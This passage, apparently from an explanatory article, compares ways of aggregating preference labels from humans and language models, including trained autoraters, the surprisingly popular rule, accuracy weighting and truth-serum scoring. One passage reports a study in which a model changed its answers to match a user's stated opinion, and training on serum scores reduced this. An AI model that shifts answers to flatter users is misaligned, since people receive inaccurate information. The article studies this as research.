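The table compares this with three alternatives. Temperature scaling adjusts an untrained model's confidence by a single number, fitted on separate examples.

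| Method | Squared error, Gemma | Agreement with majority, Gemma | Squared error, Qwen | Agreement with majority, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability after reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.157 | 72.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| Training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| Training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 85.8% |

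With the same total number of votes, many pairs with one vote each worked better than fewer pairs with ten votes each. Li and colleagues credit the greater variety of pairs, but the two versions also used different training methods, so the cause is unclear. Even the best result in the table corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points. On Gemma, temperature scaling did slightly better on calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model gives replies a 70 percent chance of winning and they win 60 percent of the time, its calibration error for those replies is 10 points.

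Li and colleagues collected the votes from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead of from people, because few datasets contain enough human votes per pair. The model voted while playing randomly chosen characters. The figures therefore show that an autorater can learn the spread of another model's answers.

On a separate set of about 1,000 pairs, the Gemma autorater trained on single votes matched the majority verdict of three human experts 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for GPT-4. Their F1 scores, which also reflect how well a model handles the less common verdicts, were almost equal, at 0.622 and 0.618. This comparison used only the majority's choice, so it didn't test whether the models' stated percentages match real splits of human opinion.

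### Which uses a model's forecast can serve

A model's forecast can stand in for missing votes if the company checks it against real votes on a sample of items. It is a poor substitute for raters' forecasts in the surprisingly popular rule, which works because those forecasts reflect what the raters know and don't know. In the medical example, where 30 of 100 raters object, a perfect model would forecast 30 percent. The forecast would match the votes, so the rule couldn't produce a label. A model that overestimates agreement might forecast 5 percent, and the rule would then label the reply unsafe whether the objectors had spotted a dangerous dose or just distrusted machines.

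The gap between a model's forecast and raters' actual judgments could still help a company choose items for review. But a model's forecast can't make raters think about other people, because the raters no longer make the prediction themselves.

### When models vote on one another's answers

If models do the labelling, a company can compute their forecasts from past answers instead of asking for them. Ai, Pan and colleagues did this in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which shares its main title with the study of rater groups mentioned earlier. For example, if one model picks A in 80 percent of the cases where a second model picks A, then the second model's forecast when it picks A is an 80 percent chance that the first will too. The method requires many questions but no answer key.

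Ai and colleagues assume that every model does at least as well as guessing and that the models' errors are independent. They prove that the surprisingly popular rule then gives the correct answer a smaller lead on average than a majority vote does.

In one example, four models choose between two answers, and two of the models are always right while the other two guess at random. A quarter of the time, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied. The two accurate models always agree, so their agreement is unsurprising, and the rule picks the guessers' wrong answer. The rule is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

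The researchers' alternative, Inverse Surprising Popularity, replaces each forecast with the one the model would have made if it had given a different answer. With four models and two answers, their formulas imply that either rule can change the result only when the vote is tied. The surprisingly popular rule then picks the answer given by the two models that usually agree less with each other, while the inverse rule picks the other pair's answer. The inverse rule is always right in the example, but it would do worse if two models often agreed because they shared misconceptions.

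In tests on real models, the researchers formed 16 panels of four. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the surprisingly popular rule did worse than the majority in all 16. On UltraFeedback, a set of preference data, it did better in 15, by 1.5 points on average over all the panels. The paper's conclusion that the rule is weaker than majority voting therefore doesn't hold for the data closest to chatbot training. (UltraFeedback's answer key comes from GPT-4, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.)

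The inverse rule also beat the majority in the same 15 panels. If the theory described these models correctly, the two rules would break every tie in opposite ways, so they couldn't both beat random tie-breaking. This may be because some models favour options in a particular position in the list. On a third dataset, GPT-3.5 picked the first option 76 percent of the time, and a rule that compares answers with their expected frequency may partly correct for this kind of bias.

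The best results in the paper came from weighting models by accuracy. With two possible answers, the ideal weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that a model is right. A model that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60 percent gets 0.41, so one of the better models outweighs five of the weaker ones combined.

A company can estimate these accuracies from how often pairs of models agree, or by treating the inverse rule's answers as a temporary answer key. With the strongest model from each of four families, both methods scored 73.7 percent on UltraFeedback, compared with 72.2 for majority vote, and 90.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 89.3. The best single model scored 91.0 on MMLU, but a company without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was.

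Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, also inferred the reliability of nine small models from their agreement on 1,560 questions. Their method did about as well as weights learned from correct answers. Keeping the full spread of each model's answers gained 8.4 points over a majority vote, and weighting the models added another 5.5.

### The truth serum among models

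In Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), four language models judged 871 code review items. Every version of the truth serum, and the surprisingly popular rule, was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. The reported p-values are consistent with each method making six to nine correct labels wrong and fixing none. Results from a smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and science questions were in the same direction.

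The truth serum lowered calibration error by 21 to 32 percent. Liu explains that it moves extreme confidence scores toward the middle, which reduces accuracy somewhat but helps when models are overconfident. Better calibration could help a company decide which labels to send to a person, although a simpler correction such as temperature scaling might work as well. The result comes from code review, which has right and wrong answers, so it may not carry over to judgments of offensiveness.

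Mytsyk and colleagues had more success using the serum to train a model. After a user stated an opinion on a true-or-false question, they sampled 64 answers from one small model and rewarded each answer by its serum score. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80 to 93 percent, although the training used no answer key.

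The forecasts in this experiment were only approximate, because the model predicted what percentage of people would say "true" instead of how its own 64 answers would split. Removing the reward for accurate forecasts eliminated the benefit. But the Peer Truth Serum, which requires no forecasts, also worked. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from rewarding rarer answers more.

### Why models differ from human raters

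Liu gives three reasons why the serum is poorly suited to models. The models learned from much of the same text, so their errors aren't independent. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) reports that models often produce the same incorrect solution. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, at least two of the four strongest models chose the same wrong option on about an eighth of the MMLU questions, and the majority was right on only 17 percent of those questions.

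Shared training also limits how well models can forecast human judgments. If several models all overestimate agreement, averaging their forecasts won't correct the error, and they may all be poor at predicting the judgments of a group that rarely appears in the training text. But models can forecast human opinion only because they learned from what people wrote.

Models also have no stake in the payment. Telling a model that honest answers earn more doesn't give it the incentive that the serum's theory requires, though Mytsyk and colleagues created something similar by training on the score. The missing incentive matters little when a model forecasts people's judgments, because the company can compare the forecasts with real votes and train the model on the errors.

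Finally, a model's stated confidence may not reflect a coherent belief. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of two replies, untrained Qwen gave the same verdict only 50 percent of the time if asked for a probability straight away, and 64 percent if it reasoned first. Wang and colleagues found that forecasts for the whole pool changed with the profile in the prompt, which should have made no difference. This inconsistency affects forecasts of people as much as forecasts of other models. Training raised Qwen's consistency to 90 percent, and a company can also ask with the replies in both orders and average the answers. But a model can be consistent and still wrong about a group, so the company needs some labels from that group to check its forecasts.
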